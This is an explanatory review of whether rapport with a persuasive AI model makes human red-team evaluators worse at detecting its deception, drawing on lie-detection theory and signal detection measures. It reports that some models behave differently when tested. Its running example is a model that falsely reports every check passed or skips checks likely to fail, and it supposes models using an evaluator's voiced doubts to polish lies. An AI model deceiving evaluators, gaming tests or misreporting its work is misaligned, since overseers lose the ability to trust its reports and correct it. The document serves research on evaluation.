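# Does rapport with a persuasive AI model make human evaluators worse at detecting deception?

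## What it would mean for rapport to weaken an evaluator's judgement

Conversational red-teaming tests an AI model by talking with it over many turns to bring out harmful or dishonest behaviour. An evaluator questions the model or reads its answers, then judges how it behaved. A developer may rely on that judgement to decide whether to release the model and what to fix first. Judging models has also become harder. Some can now tell a test from ordinary use and change their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

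Suppose a tester gives a new model a programming job and asks it to run all the checks on its code. The model reports that every check passed. She spends the next four hours asking about the work, and its replies are quick, good-humoured and attentive to things she mentioned in the morning. Twice it admits a mistake before she has pressed the point. By evening she likes the model, and she opens an evaluation form that asks whether it misled her at any time.

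No known experiment has varied people's rapport with a model and then measured how well they detect its lies. The evidence comes from related settings, mostly people judging other people, and applying it to AI models requires clear definitions. "Rapport" is easy to confuse with trust or familiarity, and an evaluator can become "worse" at detecting deception in at least two senses, which call for different remedies.

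### Deception and honest error

Deception means causing or trying to cause a false belief, on purpose or in pursuit of a goal. An honest error can cause the same false belief without serving any purpose. If a model tells a tester that every check passed when half of them never ran, the report is an error if a wrong file path stopped the checks, but deception if it arises because reports of success earn approval. *AI Deception* (2025) makes the same distinction, and its example of an error is a model that makes up plausible citations because it has no access to real ones.

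A model can deceive without saying anything false. If it skips the checks most likely to fail, it can accurately report that "every check I ran passed" and still mislead the evaluator. The definition of deception in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) covers true statements and strategic omissions as well as lies.

Definitions of deception differ on whether failed attempts count. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* follows Ward and colleagues in counting a case as deception only if the target accepts the falsehood, that is, acts as though it were true. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition by Masip and colleagues, which includes attempts "whether successful or not". The wider definition is better for studying evaluators. Under the narrower one, a lie that an evaluator saw through would not count as deception, so researchers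 could not calculate the share of lies that evaluators catch.

Purpose is the harder part of the definition to establish, because a tester sees only what the model writes. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, uses a thought experiment to show that one misleading output is not enough to establish purpose. A system flips one coin to determine whether it trades on inside information and another to determine whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and keeps quiet. This looks like a cover-up, but nothing in the system connects the silence with the trade.

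Shkolnikov's solution is to compare falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't. Suppose a model denies trades that it made but seldom claims trades that it never made. This asymmetry is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone partly explains the model's answers. Our tester could look for the same pattern by comparing how often the model reports failed checks as passed with how often it reports passed checks as failed. If the first error is much more common, random error is a poor explanation. Shkolnikov treats whether the goal came from the prompt or the training as a separate question, and the tester can give her verdict without settling it.

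### Rapport, familiarity, trust and persuasion

Rapport is a felt connection in an interaction. The usual account of its parts comes from *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), which names mutual attention, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination (the sense of being "in sync"). The paper's examples show that one part can occur without another. Teenage boys trading insults pay close attention to each other without any warmth. Old friends in a heated argument may be well coordinated but, for the moment, unfriendly. Pedestrians at a busy crossing coordinate their steps but take no interest in one another.

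Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal propose that the basis of rapport changes as people get to know each other. Early on, people judge rapport mainly by attention and warmth, and they forgive some awkwardness. Later, they expect the conversation to run smoothly, and coordination matters more than friendliness.

They remark that a participant who feels neither interest nor warmth can still display the signs of both, and that the display can produce real rapport in the other person. So a tester may feel rapport with a model regardless of what, if anything, is going on inside it. They argue that coordination is harder to fake because it depends on being able to take the other person's perspective.

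Familiarity is knowledge of how a particular speaker normally behaves. It tends to grow alongside rapport, but it can exist alone. Someone who has read two hundred transcripts of a model without ever writing to it is familiar with it but has no rapport with it. Rapport and familiarity might have opposite effects on an evaluator's judgement. Liking a speaker may make the evaluator reluctant to doubt it, while knowing its habits may make an odd answer easier to notice. Hours of conversation build both, so a study that varies only the length of contact can't show which one changed the evaluator's judgement.

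*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) uses a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one has positive expectations of their intentions or behaviour. The tester trusts the model if she signs off its code without rerunning the checks. She might do that without rapport, with a dull program that has never failed her, or she might enjoy talking with a model and still rerun everything. Trust also differs from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model.

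Gulati and Oliver argue that trust in chatbots often comes from fluent language and social cues rather than a record of reliability. They compare chatbots to skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the organisation that deploys them. They give a reason to suspect that rapport increases trust, but they present no new data and don't measure the size of the effect.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does, by honest or dishonest means, and a persuasive model is a conversational model that can do this. If the model clears up the tester's mistaken suspicion by pointing her to the right log file, it has persuaded her without deceiving her. If it tells her a clumsy lie that she dismisses at once, it has tried to deceive her but has not persuaded her.

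### How much of rapport a text chat can carry

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal had face-to-face meetings in mind, where people also communicate through smiles, glances and well-timed pauses. Text chat lacks most of these cues. A model can still show attention by responding to what the tester wrote, and words alone can convey warmth. Coordination has to come through shared vocabulary, similar style and easy turn-taking, and the evidence suggests that chats with AI fall somewhat short in this respect.

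In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) compared 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 text conversations between two people. They scored how closely each message matched the one before it by averaging their similarity in shared words, the rate of function words such as "the" and "of", markers such as hedges and thanks, and emotional tone. In both sets, the scores fell steeply over the first tenth or fifth of the conversation. They then levelled off between people but kept falling with ChatGPT, even though the assistant expressed more warmth than the user.

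Conversations varied a lot around the average, with the assistant's matching declining in 56% of them and rising in 44%. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini, all well behind current ones. The human pairs discussed topics using reading material they were given, which is not how people use ChatGPT. Above all, the scores measure wording, and nobody asked the users whether they felt a connection.

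Still, if the pattern holds for newer models, rapport in a text chat would rest mostly on attention and warmth. Those are the parts of rapport that a speaker can most easily display without meaning them, so the tester could infer very little about the model's honesty from her good feeling toward it.

### Two ways for judgement to get worse

Claiming that rapport weakens judgement requires a way to measure judgement. Suppose an evaluator labels each of a model's answers "lie" or "honest", and someone else knows which answers were deceptive. The evaluator's lie-catch rate is the share of lies she labels "lie", and her false-alarm rate is the share of honest answers she labels "lie". Both rates are needed, because an evaluator who labels every answer "lie" catches every lie but also wrongly flags every honest answer.

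Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates two things that these rates mix together. Each answer leaves the evaluator with some amount of suspicion. Lies arouse more of it on average than truths do, but the two overlap, so some truths look shady and some lies look fine. She says "lie" whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that lies arouse and the average that truths arouse. Response bias, written c, is how far her threshold sits from the midpoint between those averages. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, which for lie detection become:

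d′ = z(catch) − z(false alarm)

c = −½[z(catch) + z(false alarm)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.40) is about −0.25. A d′ of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell lies from truths at all. A positive c means she leans towards answering "honest", and a negative c means she leans towards "lie".

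An invented example shows why the separation matters. Before any rapport has formed, an evaluator catches 50% of a model's lies and wrongly flags 40% of its honest answers. After several friendly sessions, she catches 35% and wrongly flags 26%. If she judges 100 lies and 100 truths each time, she at first gets 50 lies and 60 truths right, or 55% of the total. Afterwards she gets 35 lies and 74 truths right, or 54.5%. Both figures are close to the 54% that *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) reports as the average in lie-detection research, and researchers who compared them would conclude that rapport had almost no effect.

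Her sensitivity also stays about the same. Before rapport, d′ is 0 − (−0.25), or 0.25, and afterwards it is −0.39 − (−0.64), or about 0.25. But she now misses 65 lies in 100 instead of 50, because her threshold for calling a statement a lie has risen, with c going from 0.13 to 0.51.

The last column of the table shows a second invented outcome for comparison, in which the evaluator's threshold stays the same but she loses her ability to tell deception from honesty.

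| Invented figures | Before rapport | After, with a shift towards belief | After, with a loss of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie-catch rate | 50% | 35% | 45% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 26% | 45% |
| Missed lies | 50% | 65% | 55% |
| Accuracy, equal lies and truths | 55% | 54.5% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.25 | about 0.25 | 0 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

Both outcomes count as degraded judgement. In the last column, the evaluator flags truths exactly as often as lies, so her verdicts are worthless. In the middle column, her verdicts carry about as much information as before, but she misses more deception, which may well be the more harmful change in a safety test. A study that reports only overall accuracy would show the loss of sensitivity but could easily miss the shift towards believing the model.

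Truth bias is the general tendency to believe others. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine measures it as the share of all messages that a judge calls honest. According to his truth-default theory, listeners normally believe what they are told. In the invented example, truth bias rises from 55% to 69.5%.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of lies and truths. Levine calculates it as accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. If only one answer in ten is a lie, which may be closer to an ordinary session with a model than an even split, the evaluator's overall accuracy rises from 59% before rapport to 70% afterwards. It rises because she believes more of the answers and most of them are true, but she still misses 65% of the lies.

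Data from real experiments fit the warning. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of fourteen lie-detection experiments with 32,776 judgements, found that percentage correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, so percentage correct is a decent stand-in for sensitivity. For bias, however, the raw figures diverged from the signal detection estimates.

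The formulas separate sensitivity from bias only if suspicion follows a normal curve for both lies and truths, with the same spread in each. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the equal spread is often doubtful. Researchers can check it if evaluators give graded ratings of suspicion rather than yes-or-no verdicts. Small samples also cause problems, because an evaluator who catches all five lies in a session has a catch rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The analyst must then adjust the rate or pool more sessions.

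A change in response bias and a loss of sensitivity need different remedies. Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in response bias, and that the remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity. They also cite work on juries in which the wording of the instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent. None of this work involved AI or rapport. By analogy, though, a tester who has grown too ready to believe a model might need only a different instruction about when to flag an answer, but that won't help if she has stopped asking the questions that would expose a lie.

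## What theories of lie detection predict about rapport

Theories of how people judge honesty disagree about how rapport should affect an evaluator. Most imply that it makes her more likely to believe what she is told. One implies that it also makes it harder for her to tell lies from truths, while another implies that long acquaintance should make her a better judge. All of these theories describe people judging other people, so applying them to a human evaluating an AI model is an extrapolation.

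### Belief as the starting point

Levine's truth-default theory holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, so a listener who believes what she hears will usually be right. Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that communication also depends on listeners believing what they hear. In *When to believe lies*, Levine imagines a world in which nobody can take a message on trust and everyone has to assess each piece of information before using it. Ordinarily, listeners believe a speaker without wondering whether he is honest, which Levine calls the truth-default state. Truth bias is different, because listeners still lean towards belief after they have started to wonder.

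The truth-default state lasts until something ends it, which Levine calls a trigger. The listener may suspect that the speaker has a motive to lie, the story may be inconsistent or conflict with facts she knows, or a third party may warn her. If the trigger is strong enough, she looks for evidence, and she concludes that the speaker lied only if she finds enough of it.

A researcher's question about honesty is also a trigger, so the default is hard to observe in a laboratory. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives an example of what happens without a trigger. Experimenters often have an assistant pose as a volunteer, and the real volunteers almost never suspect it. Their accuracy is close to zero, far below the 54% that judges average when asked to look for lies.

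The tester who spent a friendly day with a coding model wasn't asked about its honesty until she filled out her form that evening. If Levine is right, she probably believed the model's morning report that every check had passed, and by evening she was judging its honesty from memory. Rapport isn't part of Levine's mechanism, but it could weaken the triggers for suspicion. Someone who likes a model may be slower to suspect that it has a motive to deceive, and more likely to dismiss an inconsistency as a mistake.

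Once people wonder whether a speaker is lying, a quick verdict tends to rest on demeanour, the overall impression of friendliness, confidence or nervousness that the speaker gives. This works when a speaker's manner matches their honesty, but not for those Levine calls mismatched, such as smooth liars and awkward people who are telling the truth. Different judges tend to agree about the same speaker, so they also make the same mistakes. That is a problem for AI testing, where many evaluators may talk to a single model. If the model sounds pleasant and assured whether or not its answers are true, adding evaluators won't cancel the error.

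People who take longer to reach a verdict can base it on what the speaker said and whether it fits the known facts. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) advises interviewers to ignore demeanour, investigate before the interview, ask questions that produce checkable answers, and check those answers. Levine reports that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies after the fact, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the story.

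He also considers building rapport good interviewing practice. His theory therefore gives no reason to expect that liking the model will make the tester worse at detecting deception, as long as she still opens the log file. The danger is that she will rely on her good feeling about the model instead of checking the log.

### Accuracy when lies are rare

Judges who believe most of what they hear will be right about truths more often than about lies. This is the veracity effect. Hee Sun Park, who came up with the idea as a master's student, worked out with Levine what it does to overall accuracy:

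accuracy = b × (lie-catch rate) + (1 − b) × (share of truths believed)

Here b is the base rate of lies. If 5% of the model's answers are lies, the invented evaluator's accuracy is 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.60, or 59.5%, before rapport and 0.05 × 0.35 + 0.95 × 0.74, or 72%, afterwards. But she misses more of the lies after rapport, whatever the base rate.

| Share of answers that are lies (invented figures) | Accuracy before rapport | Accuracy after rapport | Missed lies in 2,000 answers, before | Missed lies in 2,000 answers, after |
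|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.5% | 72% | 50 | 65 |
| 25% | 57.5% | 64.3% | 250 | 325 |
| 50% | 55% | 54.5% | 500 | 650 |
| 75% | 52.5% | 44.8% | 750 | 975 |

The two accuracy figures are equal when lies make up about 48% of the answers, and rapport improves her score when lies are less common than that. Most laboratory studies use equal numbers of lies and truths, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes as ubiquitous. At that 50% rate, rapport would barely change her score.

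If 5% of answers are lies, rapport leads the evaluator to miss 15 more lies in 2,000 answers but wrongly flag 266 fewer honest ones, each of which somebody would have had to investigate. Rapport therefore does net harm only if a missed lie is more than about 18 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed lie about skipped safety checks could easily be that harmful.

Judee Burgoon, a communication researcher who helped develop a rival theory, objects to how much weight Levine puts on the formula. *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (Burgoon, 2015) calls it a description, not an explanation. She is right as far as the arithmetic goes, because the formula holds for any judge with any pair of rates, whatever produced them. It therefore can't predict whether rapport will change those rates.

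A further assumption, that the rates stay the same as the mix of lies and truths changes, can be tested. If it holds, accuracy should rise in a straight line as honest messages become more common. Levine, Clare and colleagues found this pattern in three experiments in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, both for people who took part in the conversation and for people who only watched. Burgoon answers that the test was invalid, that her own theory can explain the results, and that judgements do change with how deceptive the messages are. If they do, the share of lies people catch in a session full of planted lies may not be the same in a session with very few.

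### From closeness to confidence

Nothing so far explains why people would believe a friend more than a stranger. McCornack and Parks offered an explanation in 1986, which Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues (2016) summarise in *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection*. In their account, people who become close grow confident that they can read each other. That confidence strengthens their truth bias, which makes them worse at detecting deception. A later study of romantic couples supported this explanation.

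The middle link is psychologically plausible. If I am sure I would notice you lying, I will take noticing nothing as a reason to believe you. After four hours with a model, a tester might likewise trust it because she knows how it talks by now and nothing seemed off. But Graham, in *Deception detection research*, cites a meta-analysis covering 2,972 judges that found no correlation between how confident people were in their judgements and how often they were right.

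The last link in the chain depends on how common lies are. By the Park-Levine formula, more belief lowers overall accuracy only if lies make up a large enough share of answers, which is nearly half in the invented example. But the chain predicts that the evaluator will catch a smaller share of lies however common they are. In signal detection terms, confidence would raise her threshold for saying "lie" and could leave her sensitivity unchanged.

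Friends may also have motives for missing lies. Morris and colleagues cite diary research in which 44% of the lies people told their friends were meant to protect the friend's feelings or make the friend feel good, and another 19% were meant to avoid conflict and keep the friendship going. Listeners have good reason to accept such lies. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) propose that people may detect a lie accurately without being aware of it, and become aware of it when being deceived would do them more harm than showing distrust. Levine calls the human unconscious "a believer" and disagrees that people have this hidden skill.

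The disagreement affects which remedy would work. If testers hold back their suspicions because open distrust feels rude, letting them report on a form the model never sees should raise the catch rate again. The form would not help testers who are overconfident in their judgement.

### What a conversation gives the deceiver

Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory focuses on the exchange rather than the listener. *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, 2001) argues that dialogue serves a liar better than monologue, even though it allows the listener to ask awkward questions.

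At the start of a conversation, a liar has to invent a plausible story while taking turns, following the other person and controlling his manner. The strain may show in hesitations or stiffness. But the two people soon settle into a rhythm that takes less effort, and they develop what the theory calls mutuality, a sense of connection that includes rapport, similarity and trust. The liar relaxes, and because listeners tend to give away their suspicions, he can repair whatever prompted them. Listeners may even supply plausible explanations for gaps in his story.

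Mutuality also strengthens the listener's truth bias, and keeping up her side of the conversation leaves her less attention for checking what she hears. Burgoon and colleagues therefore predicted that people would detect deception less accurately in dialogue than in monologue, and that accuracy would fall further as a deceptive dialogue went on. They report that an experiment with pairs of students gave some support to all their hypotheses.

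A chat with a model is interactive in some of the ways the theory describes. Each reply depends on the previous message, both sides contribute, and answers arrive within seconds or minutes. Other parts of the theory fit badly. Text has no trembling voice or stiff posture, so a model has no such early signs of deception to bring under control. The conversation also leaves a log, which face-to-face talk normally doesn't.

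Feedback is the part that applies most directly to AI models. Everything the tester types, including any doubt she expresses, becomes input to the model's next reply. If she writes that the test results look suspiciously clean, the model can respond with reassurance, an admission or extra detail. This doesn't show that models use such remarks to deceive, but a model trained or prompted towards a deceptive goal would have the information it needed to do so.

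Among the accounts that predict harm from rapport, this one gives the clearest reason to expect a loss of sensitivity. If deceptive answers improve until they look like honest ones, the evaluator will be no more suspicious of one kind than the other. A colleague who reads the log afterwards isn't affected by the mutuality, because she took no part in the conversation. But she reads the same answers, which were already shaped by the first tester's reactions.

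### Rapport as background information

The psychologist Chris Street doubts that people believe others by default. In *ALIED*, short for "adaptive lie detector", Street (2015) proposes that they make informed guesses from two kinds of information. Individuating information concerns a particular statement, such as a confession that it is false. Context-general information applies across many statements, such as that most people tell the truth most of the time, that salespeople often lie, or that "Wayne rarely lies". The less the individuating information reveals, the more people rely on context. Signs of lying are usually faint, so people rely heavily on context, and because their experience is mostly of honest people, they appear to have a standing bias towards belief.

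Suppose a model helps a tester over an afternoon and twice admits mistakes unprompted, so she comes to think of it as honest. On Street's account, she relies on that impression when the model makes a claim she can't assess. The impression should matter much less when she can check the claim against a log. The account therefore predicts that rapport will have the largest effect on answers the tester can't check.

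Guessing in this way is sensible if the impression is accurate. But a model's admission of two small mistakes is weak evidence that it would admit a large one, especially if admitting small mistakes earns approval. Street stresses that an informed guess can be badly wrong when beliefs about the speaker are false. He would like judges to be able to answer "unsure", an option that reduced the truth bias in his earlier work. Adding that option to the tester's form would show how much of her belief, if any, is only a guess.

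The adaptive account doesn't predict the size of the effect. Street lists personal relationships, and even emotion, among the kinds of context that may sway a judge, but he concedes that his account doesn't specify how people choose between them or combine them. If a tester has been told that a model deceived others but has found it entirely straightforward herself, the account can't predict which will influence her judgment more.

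Street mainly objects that truth-default theory has an open-ended list of triggers. If anything that leads to a judgement of "lie" counts as a trigger, almost no result could contradict the theory. He also cites two findings that a fixed default towards belief shouldn't allow. In some experiments, people reached "lie" verdicts as quickly and easily as "honest" ones, and police officers, who expect lies, tend to judge statements to be lies.

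Levine writes that he has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data, and that his theory's major claims have held up in tests and replications. Street acknowledges that making people suspicious sometimes reduces their truth bias without reversing it. He suggests that these people may be combining their suspicion with a general belief that others are honest.

The two accounts make different predictions when testers know that most answers in a session will be deceptive. Street would expect testers to lean towards "lie", so their accuracy should rise with the share of lies as long as other clues are weak. Levine's theory implies that some truth bias survives, so accuracy should fall as that share rises. Varying both testers' expectations and the model's friendliness would show whether rapport still helps a model avoid detection when testers have good reason to doubt it.

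### Knowing how the speaker normally behaves

Familiarity could instead make lies easier to detect. Morris and colleagues set out the case that friends, who know each other's normal behaviour and way of speaking, may notice departures that a stranger would miss. Levine's work lends this some support, although he has little confidence in behavioural cues. He reports that the same cue can indicate lying in one speaker, mean nothing in another and indicate honesty in a third. Averaged over many speakers, such cues are almost worthless, but someone who knows one speaker well could in principle learn which cues indicate lying in that speaker.

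Familiarity also helps people judge the content of what someone says. Levine mentions that he has no visual memory and is dyslexic, so he may describe a real event without visual detail or transpose parts of it. A stranger might mistake that for evasion, but someone who knows him would not. Similarly, a tester who knows that a model often misnumbers steps in long tasks won't mistake the habit for a cover-up. Such knowledge would improve her sensitivity, so she would raise fewer false alarms and perhaps catch more lies.

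When Morris and colleagues followed new friendships, close friends' advantage over strangers at detecting lies grew, mostly because the person being judged had started to communicate differently and less because of the judges' own skill. A model's parameters usually stay fixed while testers talk with it, so testers can't count on it becoming easier to read, as a friend might, even if its style adapts within a conversation.

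A baseline also has to come from answers known to be honest. If the model has been misleading the tester since the morning, her sense of what is normal includes misleading answers. Checking a sample of early answers against the logs would give her a sounder baseline than hours of pleasant conversation.

### Whether the truth default carries over to machines

Levine's theory is about human conversation, where people are usually honest. The evidence on whether models are usually honest is mixed. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) tested models without instructing them to deceive and found "non-trivial levels of deception", with an average score of 0.41 on a measure of belief misalignment, which is not the share of statements that were lies. Deception was most frequent in a charity task that involved persuasion. The models tested, which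 included Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o mini, are far behind current ones.

By contrast, *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models produced the least reasoning text when told to answer truthfully, in nearly every category tested. It cites an earlier suggestion that honesty may be a stable default for models that can reason. But the models lied because they were told to, and following any unusual instruction may take extra reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that misleads someone to achieve a goal.

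Even if models are mostly honest in ordinary use, red-teaming tries to provoke dishonesty, so testers can't assume the same rate of honesty. Levine recommends trust where most communication is honest and being fooled does little harm, and suspicion where deception is widespread or dangerous. Being fooled in a safety evaluation can do serious harm, so his advice supports suspicion there even if most of the model's answers are honest.

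A listener also needs some way to see why the speaker might lie. Motive is strong evidence when the speaker is a person. In an experiment Street cites, judges who knew the speaker's incentives were almost always right. When they could also observe the speaker's behaviour, their accuracy fell to just under 80%, apparently because they gave weight to weaker clues. People who judge a model by how it comes across in conversation may make the same mistake.

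A model's incentives are harder to infer than a person's. It lacks familiar human motives, such as earning a commission or protecting a marriage, and the tester may not know whether its training rewarded reports of success. It is also unclear what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model as believing what it states consistently, then checks whether it contradicts that belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

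Suspecting a motive to lie may not be enough to detect deception. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* (2020), readers judged statements about sexual harassment. Hinting at a motive to lie generally made readers believe the statements less, but not when the statements were of high quality. Models can easily produce polished, detailed statements. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) describes a "Fluency Trap", in which readers who haven't verified a text's source judge it by its detail and fluency.

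Other triggers don't depend on guessing what a model is after. A tester can notice that two answers conflict or, if she knows the relevant facts, that a claim contradicts them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims persuaded people more than false ones only when those people were already confident about the answer. The difference was smaller with AI persuaders than with human ones. A tester working outside her expertise would therefore get little protection from comparing claims with what she knows.

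The truth-default state also requires that nobody has warned the listener. A red-teamer hunting for lies is no longer in that state, so Levine's near-zero detection rate doesn't apply to her, though it may apply to a colleague who is rating the same model for helpfulness and isn't thinking about honesty. Levine holds that warnings reduce truth bias without removing it, so the red-teamer may still have some. Familiarity may also weaken the effect of warnings. Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995) explicitly warned people that someone might be HIV-positive, and those who became more familiar with the person still lowered their estimates of the risk.

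Researchers disagree about whether distrust makes people worse at detecting lies, so stronger warnings may not help evaluators. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) reported that distrustful judges rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, partly because they relied on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine finds this implausible because the behaviours in question, such as averted gaze and changes of posture, carry almost no information about whether someone is lying. Relying on them should therefore reduce accuracy to chance, not far below it. He suspects that the study happened to use untypical speakers. He reads the research as showing that suspicion makes people better at identifying lies but worse at recognising truths, so that overall accuracy stays roughly the same.

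In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) reply that their critic conflates suspicion, which is being unsure of someone's motives, with distrust, which is expecting the worst of them. They add that at least one false belief about lying, that liars move their hands more, is the reverse of the truth, so relying on it could push accuracy below chance.

This distinction is useful for writing instructions to evaluators, since "this model may or may not mislead you" and "assume this model is misleading you" could have different effects. The experiment used only non-verbal behaviour, which a text chat lacks. A distrustful evaluator would need some other false belief to make the same mistake, perhaps that hedged answers are dishonest.

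## Experiments on friends, strangers and conversation partners as judges

The experiments closest to the question compare judges with different relationships to a speaker. Some compare friends with strangers, some compare people in a conversation with people who only watch it, and some follow new friends for several months. All of them test people judging people, so none is direct evidence about AI models. They also differ in which part of the relationship they test. Friends like the speaker and have known them for a long time. Neither is true of an interviewer who met the speaker ten minutes ago, but she has to keep a conversation going, which might weaken her judgement for a separate reason.

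### Friends and couples

The evidence that closeness makes people worse judges comes mainly from couples. In 1992 Levine and McCornack tested whether closeness makes people overconfident. According to Morris and colleagues' summary, partners who felt surer that they could read each other were more inclined to believe each other and judged each other less accurately. But researchers can't assign people to couples at random, so a trusting temperament could make someone both confident in a partner and quick to believe them, even if the confidence itself had no effect.

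Anderson (1999), whose study Morris and colleagues also describe, compared partners with strangers. People judged whether a speaker was being honest about finding somebody else attractive. When the speaker was their own partner, they were less accurate and more likely to believe the speaker, particularly if the partner was falsely denying an attraction. They seem to have missed the lies they least wanted to find, which is a different problem from overconfidence. Someone testing an AI model may also be reluctant to find deception, because it could delay a release that her team has worked on for months.

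Other evidence suggests that closeness doesn't simply make people worse at detecting deception. In *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates*, Comadena found that intimates were generally more accurate than friends at detecting deception about both facts and emotions. Wives also judged their husbands more accurately than husbands judged their wives. But the study compared two kinds of close relationship, so it can't show whether either group would have been more accurate than strangers.

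In most laboratory studies, the speakers lie because a researcher told them to. In *Deception and Its Detection* (Van Swol, Malhotra and Braun, 2012), participants could lie for their own gain. They played an ultimatum game, in which a sender gets a sum of money and offers a receiver a share. The receiver didn't know the total, so a sender with $20 could claim to have $10 and present $5 as an even split. Some pairs were friends and some were strangers.

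Friends showed more truth bias than strangers did, meaning they more readily believed what they were told, and they were no better at detecting deception. Neither group detected it at a rate above chance. The lack of a difference in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret, because if strangers were already guessing, friends could hardly be less able to tell lies from truth. Stronger truth bias lowers the share of lies people catch, but it can leave their overall accuracy unchanged.

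The extra belief was partly justified, since senders were less likely to deceive friends than strangers. This is a serious obstacle to applying the result to AI. A tester who has grown fond of a model may show the same truth bias toward it as she would toward a friend, but she has no comparable assurance that it will deceive her less than it deceives anyone else.

### People in the conversation and people watching it

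An evaluator can build some rapport in a single session, long before friendship is possible. Experiments that compare participants in a conversation with observers bear on this situation. In *Interpersonal deception*, Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991) had an interviewer question people who either told the truth or deceived. Fifty observers then each watched recordings of two of the interviews. The interviewers judged the people they had questioned to be more truthful than the observers did, and they detected deception less accurately.

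Interviewers and observers also relied on different cues. When nobody had mentioned deception, observers used more accurate behavioural cues than interviewers did. Once the researchers told them about it, interviewers relied on misleading facial cues and observers on misleading vocal ones. So observers chose better cues than interviewers when they weren't looking for lies, whereas a colleague asked to audit a transcript for deception would be looking for them.

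Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, reported the same pattern, with people who took part in a conversation evaluating the speaker more leniently than observers did and detecting deception less accurately. This may not be fully independent confirmation, because Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001) mention that Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon had already compared participants with observers using conversations from the 2001 experiment.

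Neither comparison isolates rapport, because a participant who may feel connected to the speaker also has to listen, plan her next question and manage her own manner. If this workload is what harms her judgement, a text chat should spare a tester most of the harm, because she can pause and reread the answers. Pausing won't help much if the cause is the connection. Burgoon and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged each other more leniently face to face than through some medium. That suggests the effect would be weaker in text, but it doesn't show whether workload or connection explains the difference.

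The 2001 experiment bears most directly on the question because Burgoon and colleagues measured felt rapport and detection in the same conversations. They recruited 64 students, half of whom brought a same-sex friend they had known for at least six months. The researchers paired the other half with strangers. Their tables list 32 senders in each condition, which implies 64 pairs rather than 64 people.

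One member of each pair, the sender, worked through a set of cards with topics such as the most significant person in their life or a mistake they had made recently. A small coloured number on a card told the sender to deceive the listener in whatever way came naturally, such as by lying outright, answering vaguely or leaving something out. Half of the senders were truthful on the first two topics and deceptive on the next two, and the other half did the reverse. Pairs in the dialogue condition discussed every topic, while in the monologue condition the sender covered them all and the listener stayed silent. The listeners didn't know about the deception, and the researchers told them that their main goal was to keep things flowing smoothly.

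Afterwards the listeners rated how much rapport, similarity and trust they had felt, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score on a seven-point scale. Friends scored 5.14 after dialogue and 4.68 after monologue. Strangers scored 4.41 and 4.14 on an early topic, but the difference disappeared on the next topic, when they scored 4.42 and 4.51. Conversation therefore created more of a sense of connection than listening in silence, but among strangers the advantage was small and short-lived. Because the score combines rapport with trust, it can't distinguish liking a speaker from trusting them.

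The evidence on detection is weaker. The closest support for the prediction that dialogue makes listeners less accurate was a combined effect of format and order, in which accuracy was lowest when a dialogue opened with deception. Its p-value was 0.077, meaning that if there were no real effect, an effect at least this large would occur by chance about 8 times in 100. Psychologists usually require fewer than 5 in 100. The text reports a second combined effect, of format and time, as significant, although its p-value was 0.093. There was no clear support for the further prediction that accuracy would fall as a deceptive dialogue went on.

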